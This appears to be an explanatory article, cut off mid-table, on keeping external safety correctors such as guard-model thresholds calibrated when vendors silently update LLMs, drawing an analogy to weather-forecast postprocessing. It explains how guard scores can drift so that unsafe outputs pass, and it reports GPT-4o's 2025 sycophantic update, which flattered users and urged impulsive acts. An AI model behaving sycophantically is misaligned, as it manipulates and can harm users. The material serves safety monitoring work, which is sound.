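# Keeping an external safety corrector calibrated when the vendor changes the underlying model

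## Safety correctors and the weather forecaster's version of the problem

A safety corrector is software outside a language model that scores, blocks or rewrites the model's outputs to make them safer. Companies that build products such as tutoring apps or customer-service assistants on a proprietary model often add their own corrector. The vendor that owns the model runs it on its own machines, and these companies can only send it text and receive text back. They cannot retrain the model or look inside it, so the corrector is the part of the safety system they control.

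To set up a corrector, engineers collect outputs from the vendor model, label each one safe or unsafe, and adjust the corrector until its decisions agree with the labels well enough. This fits the corrector to the errors of the model version that produced those outputs. Vendors change their models often, sometimes through silent updates, which alter the served system's behaviour without a disclosure tied to a named version and date. After a change, the corrector still returns scores, but engineers can't tell from the scores alone whether they still mean the same thing.

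Weather services have faced a very similar problem for more than fifty years. They correct the output of computer forecast models with statistics fitted to the models' past errors, but the modelling centres keep upgrading the models.

### What a corrector does to an output

Suppose a user asks a household-advice assistant how to clear a blocked drain. The vendor model lists sensible steps, except for the last, which recommends using an acid cleaner straight after bleach. Mixing the two releases chlorine gas, so the output is unsafe.

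The commonest corrector is a guard model with a threshold. A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that judges whether a prompt or an output is unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual design: the guard receives the user's text and the response, and generates a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Behind each candidate word lies a raw number, its logit. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the rule that turns the logits u (for "unsafe") and s (for "safe") into a probability:

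p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

If the drain answer gets u = 3.4 and s = 0.5, its score is 0.95. The system acts on any output that scores at or above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.9 the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of unsafe outputs let through) and raises the false alarm rate (the share of safe outputs acted on).

The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) gives a risk score from 0 to 100, with preset thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An operator with a small labelled set can instead try every threshold and keep the one that performs best on that set. A threshold that stops most harmful answers can also interrupt many benign ones. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built a guard that rescores an answer after each sentence and cuts it off once the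 score passes the threshold, so it may withhold only the last step of a harmful answer. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones.

A rewriting corrector returns a new text. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a small model that takes the question and the original answer and writes a corrected answer. In the drain example, it should return the same steps without the acid cleaner, perhaps with a warning. The training data consisted of questions, answers from several open models, and revisions of those answers by human annotators and two stronger language models. Ji and colleagues trained the corrector first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. It needs no access to the upstream model's internals, and they ran one trained corrector on eleven different models. The version with seven billion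 parameters raised harmlessness by 23.8% on average, but the gain varied widely with the upstream model. On one set of harmful questions, it was 70.7% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a good deal.

Some correctors only adjust the guard's scores before they reach the threshold. The standard example is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a single number T, the temperature, chosen on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards one half. With T = 2, the drain answer's score falls from 0.95 to 0.81. *UniGuard* (2026) notes that the predicted class stays the same for any positive T, because a score above one half remains above one half. This holds only when the threshold is one half. A company that keeps its threshold at 0.9 after scaling with T = 2 will now let the drain answer through. The equivalent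 threshold on the new scale is 0.75.

### Calibration and ranking

The reason to prefer 0.81 to 0.95 is that it may be the truer number. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the outputs scored 0.8 unsafe, about 80% should be unsafe. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, taken over groups of similar confidence. Confidence here means the probability attached to the verdict, so an output scored 0.05 unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.95. In symbols, with n_b of the N outputs falling in group b,

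ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Take an invented guard and 1,000 labelled outputs:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.97 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.072 |

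The last column adds up to 0.099, an ECE of 9.9%. Most of it comes from the bottom row, where the guard is nearly certain but wrong 15% of the time.

Real guards look much like this, or worse. Liu and colleagues measured nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. When the guards classified responses, average ECE ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Temperature scaling can help a great deal. A single fitted temperature cut the ECE of Na's guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. It helps less when the labelled data come from a different source than the data the guard classifies. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. Average ECE on responses fell for eight guards, mostly by a few points, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the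 ninth, which had been the best calibrated.

Calibration is separate from ranking, the ability to give unsafe outputs higher scores than safe ones. Suppose a guard scores 100 outputs at 0.9, of which 90 are unsafe, and 900 at 0.1, of which 90 are unsafe. It is perfectly calibrated. If every 0.9 becomes 0.6 and every 0.1 becomes 0.02, the outputs stay in the same order, so the ranking is just as good. But 90% of the outputs scored 0.6 are unsafe, and a threshold of 0.8, which used to catch the upper group, now catches nothing.

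The opposite failure is a guard that is perfectly calibrated but useless. Of the same 1,000 outputs, 180 are unsafe, a base rate of 18%. A guard that scores every output 0.18 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate one output from another. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day has the same problem. In *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) call agreement with observed frequencies reliability and distinguish it from resolution, which concerns how closely forecasts follow what happens. They warn that calibrating a forecast sometimes reduces its resolution.

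One published guard can also rank content better than another yet be worse calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports both properties on the same datasets. It measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold and has a maximum of 100. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B ranked far better than Llama Guard 3 8B (89.8 against 57.9) and had a worse ECE (12.0% against 7.7%). But on BeaverTails, which consists of model responses, Qwen3Guard did better on both.

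If the corrector has lost only its calibration, a new temperature or threshold may be enough to repair it, but neither can restore a lost ranking, because both leave the order of the outputs unchanged. A threshold also needs some spread in the scores. Na tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When held to a false alarm rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

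### Model output statistics and perfect prog

A weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere on a grid, from physical equations. Its forecast for a particular town tends to be off in regular ways, partly because the model's terrain is a crude copy of the real hills. The meteorologists Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined the classic remedy in 1972, in a passage that NOAA's *What is MOS?* still quotes. Model output statistics, or MOS, means finding a statistical relationship between the thing to be forecast and the variables that a numerical model predicts. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

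corrected = a + b × forecast

Meteorologists fit a and b to pairs of the model's past forecasts and the temperatures the weather station then recorded, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For example, five forecasts for a town might be 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C, and the observed temperatures 13, 17, 21, 26 and 30 °C. The average forecast is 20 and the average observation is 21.4. Multiplying each forecast's difference from its average by the matching observation's difference from its average, then adding the products, gives 215. The squared differences of the forecasts add up to 250. So b = 215/250 = 0.86, and a = 21.4 − 0.86 × 20 = 4.2. If the model now forecasts 12 °C, the corrected forecast is 4.2 + 0.86 × 12, or about 14.5 °C. This model forecasts about three degrees too cold in cool weather and is nearly accurate in hot weather, so the correction adds warmth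 roughly where it is needed. If an upgrade removes the cold bias, the old correction will still add that warmth.

Operational equations have more terms, typically 10 to 20 predictors, according to *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, a set of University of Maryland class notes from a textbook by Kalnay. The notes compare errors in day-ahead temperature forecasts at eight US stations in the summer of 1997. The raw model had a root mean square error of 5.36 degrees. A one-predictor regression reduced the error to 2.67, but that figure is optimistic because the regression was tested on the same data used to fit it. Full MOS, with several years of training, had an error of 2.29. To work at its best, according to the notes, MOS needs a training period of at least several years and a model that doesn't change during or after that period.

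MOS also handles yes-or-no events, and its output for these is the most similar to a guard model's score. UCAR's *Intelligent Use of Model-Derived Products*, a training module for forecasters, gives the example of more than a tenth of an inch of rain in three hours. The regression uses past cases coded 1 if it rained that much and 0 if it did not, and a result of 0.3 is read as a 30% chance.

Perfect prog, short for perfect prognosis, is the older approach. Meteorologists fit the equation on observations alone, for instance relating the measured thickness of a layer of air to whether rain or snow fell beneath it. They then feed in the model's forecast of the thickness as if it were perfect. Even if the fitted relationship is sound, errors in the forecast carry through to the result. This weakness showed up before computer forecasts were in routine use. In 1948 William Klein related rainfall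 in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air. Glahn (2020) recounts in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* that Klein's method picked the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had drawn in advance.

MOS removes the systematic part of such errors, because it is fitted to data that contain them. It also accounts for forecasts getting worse further into the future. But it needs an archive of the model's forecasts, and UCAR warns that improving the model will make MOS guidance worse until developers update the archive. Perfect prog needs no forecast archive and is likely to improve as the model does, but it leaves the model's systematic errors in the result.

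This dependence on a stable model was an obstacle from the beginning. Glahn recalls that in the mid-1960s he thought it obvious that the equations should rest on actual forecasts, but the operational models were changing too fast for anyone to collect a long enough sample. He and Lowry adapted two existing models into a small one of their own and built up a record of its forecasts. The first MOS product, surface winds for 105 stations in the eastern United States, went out in June 1968. Its equations were fitted to only a few months of data, with all the stations pooled. Klein's perfect prog temperatures for 131 cities followed in September. MOS eventually became the preferred method, and by Glahn's account perfect prog has largely disappeared from day-to-day forecasting. But MOS still depends on a stable model, so the problem returns with every upgrade. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019) write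 in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* that for most correction schemes, a model change requires considerable effort for reforecasting, which means computing forecasts for past dates with the new model.

### Where the two problems match

The parts line up as follows.

| Weather service | Company with a safety corrector |
|---|---|
| Forecast model | Vendor model |
| Forecast for a place and time | Output for a prompt |
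| Observation at the station | Safety label on the output |
| MOS equation, fitted on one model's forecasts | Threshold, temperature or rewriter fitted on one version's outputs |
| Perfect prog equation, fitted on observations alone | Guard model trained on labelled text from other sources |

The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Model output statistics* describes using MOS to correct a variable that the weather model forecasts or to predict one that it does not. A rewriter resembles the first use, and a guard model resembles the second, since the vendor model does not normally supply a safety label with its text.

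The bottom row of the table is the loosest match. A forecast temperature can differ from the actual temperature, but a model's output is the text the user receives, so there is no "true" output for it to differ from. A general-purpose guard instead leaves uncorrected how often the vendor model produces something unsafe and how it tends to word it. Liu and colleagues split a set of responses to jailbreak attacks (prompts built to defeat a model's safety training) by the model that had written them. One guard, Llama-Guard2, had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. These were different models, not successive versions of one, so the spread is probably wider than a routine update would cause. Still, it shows that calibration depends on the vendor model as well as the guard.

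Many companies therefore combine the two methods. They use a guard trained elsewhere, as in perfect prog, and fit its threshold to their own vendor model, as in MOS. UCAR's module has a parallel example. Forecasters often expect cloud where a model predicts relative humidity of 70%. If the model has a dry bias, cloud will turn up at a predicted 60% or 65%, and a forecaster who sticks to 70% will miss it. The right threshold for that model is lower than the right one for the atmosphere, and it stays right only as long as the model keeps its dry bias. Similarly, a company might lower its guard's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 because its vendor model phrases dangerous advice mildly. The new threshold stays right only as long as the model keeps phrasing it that way.

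The comparison with weather forecasting fails most seriously at the observation. A thermometer reading of 14 °C at noon on 3 March can be used to check any model's forecast for that time, including one computed later by a new model, so one archive of observations serves every version. A safety label, however, applies only to the output that was labeled. When a new version of the vendor model answers the drain question, it may leave out the acid cleaner, keep it but add a warning, or recommend something else that is dangerous. The "unsafe" label on the old answer doesn't show whether the new one is safe. A company can run all its saved prompts through the new version in an afternoon, but it can't fit a corrector on the new outputs until someone labels them.

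Some labels still apply after the model changes. A prompt label that records whether the user's request was harmful does not depend on which model answered, and an output that the new model repeats word for word can keep its old label if the policy has not changed. Weather forecasters do not need that last condition, because a thermometer reading is a measurement. A safety label is a judgement under a policy, so the same text can be unsafe under *FlexGuard*'s strict setting and safe under its loose one.

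## What vendors can change, what they disclose, and what has gone wrong

A company that uses a vendor's model specifies it by name, such as gpt-5.4 or claude-sonnet-4-6, and the vendor decides what runs under that name. The vendor controls both the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and the software that processes the model's inputs and outputs. A change to any of these can alter the outputs that the corrector receives.

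### What can change behind one name

Vendors can change a model's weights through further training without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, each with new training.

Vendors can also keep the same weights but round them to fewer digits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and speeds up the model, but it slightly shifts the probabilities from which the model picks each word. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of two companies that host OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI states that it uses a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its precision.

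The other parts lie outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. A company that calls a model directly usually writes its own system prompt, but one that builds on a vendor's ready-made agent may get the vendor's. Vendors also run their own safety filters, and the same model can come with different filters. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies default content filters to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own service does not. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a monitor that checks agents' work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation.

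Routing determines which machine, or even which model, handles a request. Retrieval adds documents to the prompt, so answers can change when the document collection changes. Serving software splits text into tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), picks each next token, and limits how long the model may reason. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had optimized this software and that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster. It said the weights were unchanged but did not say whether the outputs had changed.

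### What a snapshot holds still

Customers can avoid some of these changes by using a snapshot instead of an alias. A snapshot is an identifier meant to denote one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the vendor can point to a newer version. Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Anthropic is the most specific about what a snapshot covers. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but reserves the right to change the infrastructure around the model.

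| Part of the system | Does an Anthropic model ID hold it still? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| "Configuration" (Anthropic does not define the term) | Yes |
| Vendor's safety filters | No |
| Routing | No |
| Serving software | No; Anthropic names the sampling logic, which picks each next token |
| Numerical precision, system prompt, retrieval | Anthropic does not mention them |

Anthropic says that infrastructure updates have occasional, minor effects, and that such an update is the most likely explanation if a model's behavior changes while its ID stays the same. A new safety filter may well have only a minor effect for most customers, but it acts on the same outputs that a corrector is meant to catch. In earlier documentation, Anthropic promised more broadly that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and "do not change."

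A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", but it is an alias because it follows whatever model ChatGPT currently runs. OpenAI moved it to a new model four times between its release in May 2026 and October 7.

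OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between snapshots, and recommends that customers pin a snapshot and run evaluations for their own applications. It does not list which parts of the system stay fixed under a pinned name. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a stronger promise the company made in 2023, that for pinned models "we won't make changes that impact the outputs."

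Google sorts Gemini names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name is an alias, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it switches the model behind one. It recommends stable names for most production apps but says only that stable models "usually don't change." On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.5-flash, its own example of a stable name, less than five months after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. The same day, it redirected gemini-3.7-flash, then eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash. Google's changelog does not mention either change before that day.

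Redirecting a model name keeps customers' products running, but a company that missed Google's notice would have kept receiving normal-looking text from a model whose outputs it had never used to fit its corrector. If Google had switched the old model off, requests would have failed and engineers would have known within minutes.

Snapshots are also available only for a limited time. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The GPT-5 snapshot dated August 7, 2025 will shut down on December 11, 2026, about sixteen months later. A company can keep using an old snapshot while it refits its corrector, but only until the vendor retires it.

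### What outsiders can check

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of this the public can see. It covers nine vendors, with 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosting companies, which serve other developers' models, on four separate questions. One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to each vendor's API (the interface through which a customer's software calls the model). Every score has a quotation, a link and an access date. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the vendors independently, so it is unknown how closely a second rater would have agreed.

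The vendors averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta restricted access to its API during parts of the study. Because the scores measure disclosure, a vendor that published nothing would score badly even if it never changed its models.

All nine vendors offer identifiers that include a version or date. Five document an identifier that customers can pin, and two publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to. Eight keep a public changelog, but these record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour, and only two flag changes that matter for safety. Fewer than half of the vendors document behaviour changes in existing versions, though Abraham and Bucknall give the number as four of nine in the running text and three of nine in the score beside it.

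None of the nine lets an outsider confirm that a response came from the version that the vendor evaluated for safety. For GPT-5, OpenAI published a safety document with scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document does not match these to the systems tested. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the snapshot it evaluated. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also cannot verify that the weights, system prompt and filters used under that snapshot's name are the ones Anthropic tested.

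This makes vendors' own safety figures less useful for maintaining a corrector. Six of the nine vendors publish safety comparisons between versions. A company could use such a comparison to learn early that the base rate of unsafe outputs has changed, but it cannot confirm that the comparison describes the system it is calling.

Better identifiers are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate computes each deployment's identifier from its contents, so the identifier changes whenever the contents do, and it keeps old versions available. A customer who records the identifier during testing can later check that the same files are in use. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample.

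*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion. It reviews the documentation of 13 providers, seven model developers and six hosts, against a three-part standard. A provider has to name the version it evaluated, show customers which version is serving them, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to evaluate again. No provider met the full standard. In the paper's four small experiments on live systems, behaviour varied between hosts of the same DeepSeek model, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated testing under settings meant to remove randomness. Without better disclosure, an outsider cannot trace such variation to a particular cause.

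Companies can test the service themselves, but six of the nine vendors on the Scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

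An ordinary customer checking its own product faces much less risk than a rival laboratory, and OpenAI tells customers to run evaluations. The risk is greater for a company that sells its corrector as a product, because vendors offer their own moderation tools, or for one that wants to publish comparisons between vendors. Regular probing, which means sending a model the same inputs to see whether its responses change, could also count as benchmarking under wording as broad as Cohere's. Written permission is worth getting before building a monitoring system that depends on such probing.

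European Union rules give customers only limited help. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU's AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring from vendors of general-purpose models, and a code of practice adds measures on reporting updates. These duties often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial," but neither word is clearly defined. The European Commission's guidelines give a numerical test for substantial modifications, based on the amount of computation involved, but it applies mainly to further training, and a vendor can rewrite a system prompt without any training.

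Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring vendors to log every change to system prompts, filters, routing and similar components within a fixed period. Larger shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation, and large changes in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation. The log would probably be the most useful part for a company with a corrector, because engineers could compare its dates with their own records.

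### Four documented cases

Vendors have published detailed accounts of only a few faults, mostly ones that users had already complained about. These accounts are good evidence of how changes happen but a poor guide to how often they happen. Outside monitoring is more useful for estimating frequency. One project, for example, tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model).

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

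OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and restored the previous version over about 24 hours starting on Monday, so ChatGPT's behaviour had changed three times in six days under the same name.

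The account is about ChatGPT, where users cannot pin a snapshot. But a company that builds on chat-latest today would get an update like this one at about the same time as ChatGPT's users.

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 affected customers who called its models directly. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), an incident report, dates the first fault to August 5, when a bug began to degrade a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers. The effect grew from August 29. InfoQ (2025) summarizes Anthropic's later technical account, which describes three overlapping faults. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, a type of AI chip, corrupted some outputs from Sonnet 4 and two larger models. For almost two weeks, a compiler bug affected the step where Claude Haiku 3.5 narrows the choice of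 next token to the most likely candidates.

Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. According to The Decoder, its internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and the company identified them only after numerous user reports. The faults were hard to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Using a dated snapshot name did not protect customers, because the faults were in the infrastructure around the model.

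This episode is better evidence that behaviour can change behind a fixed name than the often-cited study *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, first released in 2023). The study compared two named versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and reported large differences in behaviour. This shows that a newer snapshot can behave very differently from an older one, which matters to anyone who uses an alias, but it does not show that either snapshot drifted.

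In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks," according to Fortune (2026). In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

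- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce long delays. It told users about this in the product, and reversed it on April 7 after they objected.
- On March 26 it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
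- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March, but at first it struggled to tell them apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The API was unaffected, so a company that called the models directly should have seen no difference. But the changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software. For a company using that toolkit, the outputs it had to correct could have changed even though the model's name and weights had not.

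Bug fixes also change a model's outputs. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI had fixed a smaller bug of this kind in GPT-5.4 on March 13, eight days after that model's release, and told customers that no action was required. A company that had already fitted a corrector to GPT-5.4's answers about images still needed to check it, just as a weather service would need to check its correction after its forecast model lost a cold bias. OpenAI's advice was reasonable for customers who only wanted better answers.

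## How a vendor update throws a corrector off

Suppose a weather model's forecasts run 3 degrees too cold, so forecasters add 3 to each one. On a day that reaches 20 °C, the model predicts 17 and the public gets 20. Then the modelling centre upgrades the model and removes the cold bias. The model now correctly predicts 20, but forecasters still add 3, so the public gets 23, which is 3 degrees too warm.

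A vendor can do the same harm by improving its model. A company may have lowered its corrector's threshold to catch mildly worded dangerous advice. If the vendor then trains the model to stop giving that advice, the threshold stays low, and most of what the corrector blocks will be harmless.

### What upgrades did to real weather corrections

The US National Weather Service measured this kind of harm in 2001, when modellers were preparing to upgrade its global weather model. The service's Meteorological Development Laboratory had introduced new MOS equations for the model a year earlier. *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes the test. The modellers ran the old and new versions of the model side by side, and the laboratory put both outputs through the same MOS equations and compared the results with observations at about 330 stations.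 Only the model differed, so any change in accuracy came from the upgrade.

In the first comparison, for March, the corrected temperatures were about 2 °F colder with the new version. The modellers found and fixed a contributing error in how the new version treated sunlight reflected from snow, but some cooling remained. In February the old corrected forecasts had been about 1 °F too warm, so the cooling made them slightly more accurate. It made the spring forecasts worse, and the average error of daytime maximum temperatures rose by as much as 0.5 °F, according to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001).

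The upgrade went into service in mid-May anyway because it removed false alarms for tropical storms, which mattered more to the Weather Service. Vendors make similar trade-offs. An update that helps most customers can still damage one company's corrector, and it may do so on only some kinds of prompt, much as the cooling did harm in only one of the two seasons.

A change in 2012 had the opposite effect. In mid-June, users told the Weather Service that the global model's late-afternoon forecasts were too cold and too humid over the drought-stricken central United States. The MOS forecasts had the same fault. According to the National Weather Service's *Change in Land Surface Model in Global Forecast System* (2012), modellers traced it to a table that made the simulated plants draw too much water from the soil, which left the air above them too moist and cool. A corrected table went into service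 on September 5. It removed a cold bias, as in the 3-degree example, but this time the MOS temperatures became more accurate.

The likely reason is that the MOS equations were older than the error. Magee (2012), in *bug fix for GFS 2m temps is in*, told users that the faulty table had arrived with the model's last major upgrade. The Meteorological Development Laboratory's *MOS Changes* lists new temperature equations in March 2010 and no newer ones before the fix. The Environmental Modeling Center's *Global Forecast System* lists the next model upgrades in July 2010, May 2011 and May 2012. So the equations were probably fitted to data without this cold bias and added no warmth to offset it. The error passed through to the MOS forecasts until the fix removed it. If the laboratory had refitted the equations on data containing the error, the fix might well have left MOS too warm.

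The underlying model's errors often pass through the corrector. *The Characteristics of GFS MOS Temperature Forecast Guidance Errors*, an analysis of ten years of forecasts, attributes most MOS temperature errors to the global model.

When a vendor announces that it has fixed a fault, engineers need to know whether the outputs they used to fit the corrector contained it. A company that fitted its corrector to GPT-5.4's outputs before OpenAI fixed the image bug also fitted it to the bug, unlike a company still using a corrector fitted to an earlier model.

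Some upgrades do no measurable harm. Before changing its regional model in 1990, the National Weather Service compared four weeks of MOS forecasts from the old and new versions and found only minor differences. It approved the changes with no plans to redevelop the MOS equations, according to its *NMC Models Update* (1990).

### When the base rate changes

A safety corrector can go wrong in more ways than a temperature correction can. An update can change how often the vendor's model produces unsafe outputs, what kinds it produces, and how the corrector scores the model's outputs. One update can make all three changes, but each needs a different repair.

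The base rate matters because outputs with the same score include both safe and unsafe ones, in proportions that depend on how many of each the vendor's model produces. Suppose the model produces 100,000 outputs at a base rate of 2%, or 2,000 unsafe and 98,000 safe. The corrector gives a score of 0.50 to 200 of them, and that score is calibrated because 100 are unsafe and 100 are safe. The vendor then improves the model, and the base rate falls to 0.5%, or 500 unsafe outputs and 99,500 safe ones. If the corrector still gives 0.50 to the same share of unsafe outputs and the same share of safe ones, about 25 unsafe and 102 safe outputs will get that score. Only about 20% of them are unsafe, so the calibrated score is now about 0.20.

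The general formula uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, and 0.80 has odds of 4. If the base rate moves from p to q, then

correct odds = odds from the old score × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

In the example this gives 1 × (0.005/0.995) ÷ (0.02/0.98) = 0.246. Odds of 0.246 correspond to a probability of 0.246/1.246, or about 0.20. Other scores move as follows:

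| Old score | Correct score if the base rate falls from 2% to 0.5% | Correct score if it rises from 0.5% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

A change in the base rate alone affects users, even though the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same. Suppose the corrector misses 10% of unsafe outputs and stops 1% of safe ones. At a base rate of 2%, out of 100,000 outputs, it stops 1,800 unsafe ones and 980 safe ones, and lets 200 unsafe ones through. At 0.5%, it stops 450 unsafe outputs and 995 safe ones, and lets 50 unsafe ones through. Fewer unsafe outputs reach users, but 69% of the refusals they see are mistakes, up from 35%. If the base rate rises instead, more unsafe outputs reach users.

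Rescaling repairs this fully if the company knows the new base rate. The formula adds the same number, here −1.40, to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of every score. Temperature scaling can't do that, because it only divides the log-odds. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature. The company needs a method that fits an offset as well as a multiplier, such as Platt scaling.

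The same formula shows why a guard that is well calibrated on a benchmark may be badly calibrated in service. Benchmarks often contain a much higher share of unsafe text than products do. For example, 1,106 of the 2,000 BeaverTails responses that Liu and colleagues used were unsafe. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, calculates its probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe text are equally common. If that were true in testing but only 2% of the text in service were unsafe, a text that scored 0.98 would have only a 0.50 probability of being unsafe. Lek and colleagues point out that the real ratio is often unknown.

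### When the scores move

The formula works only if the corrector scores both unsafe and safe outputs as it did before. An update can easily change how it scores both. The answer about the blocked drain had log-odds of 2.9 and a score of 0.95. Suppose the new version still recommends the acid cleaner but adds a reassuring line about opening a window. If the milder wording lowers the log-odds by 1, the score falls to 0.87, and a corrector with a threshold of 0.9 lets the answer through.

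How well the company can repair this depends on what happens to the safe outputs. In the invented example below, the log-odds follow a bell curve centred on −2 for safe outputs and one centred on 4 for unsafe outputs, both with a standard deviation of 2.

| Situation | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 18% | 1.8% |
| All log-odds fall by 1 | 0.90 | 34% | 0.5% |
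| All log-odds fall by 1, company lowers threshold | 0.77 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Only unsafe outputs' log-odds fall by 1 | 0.90 | 34% | 1.8% |
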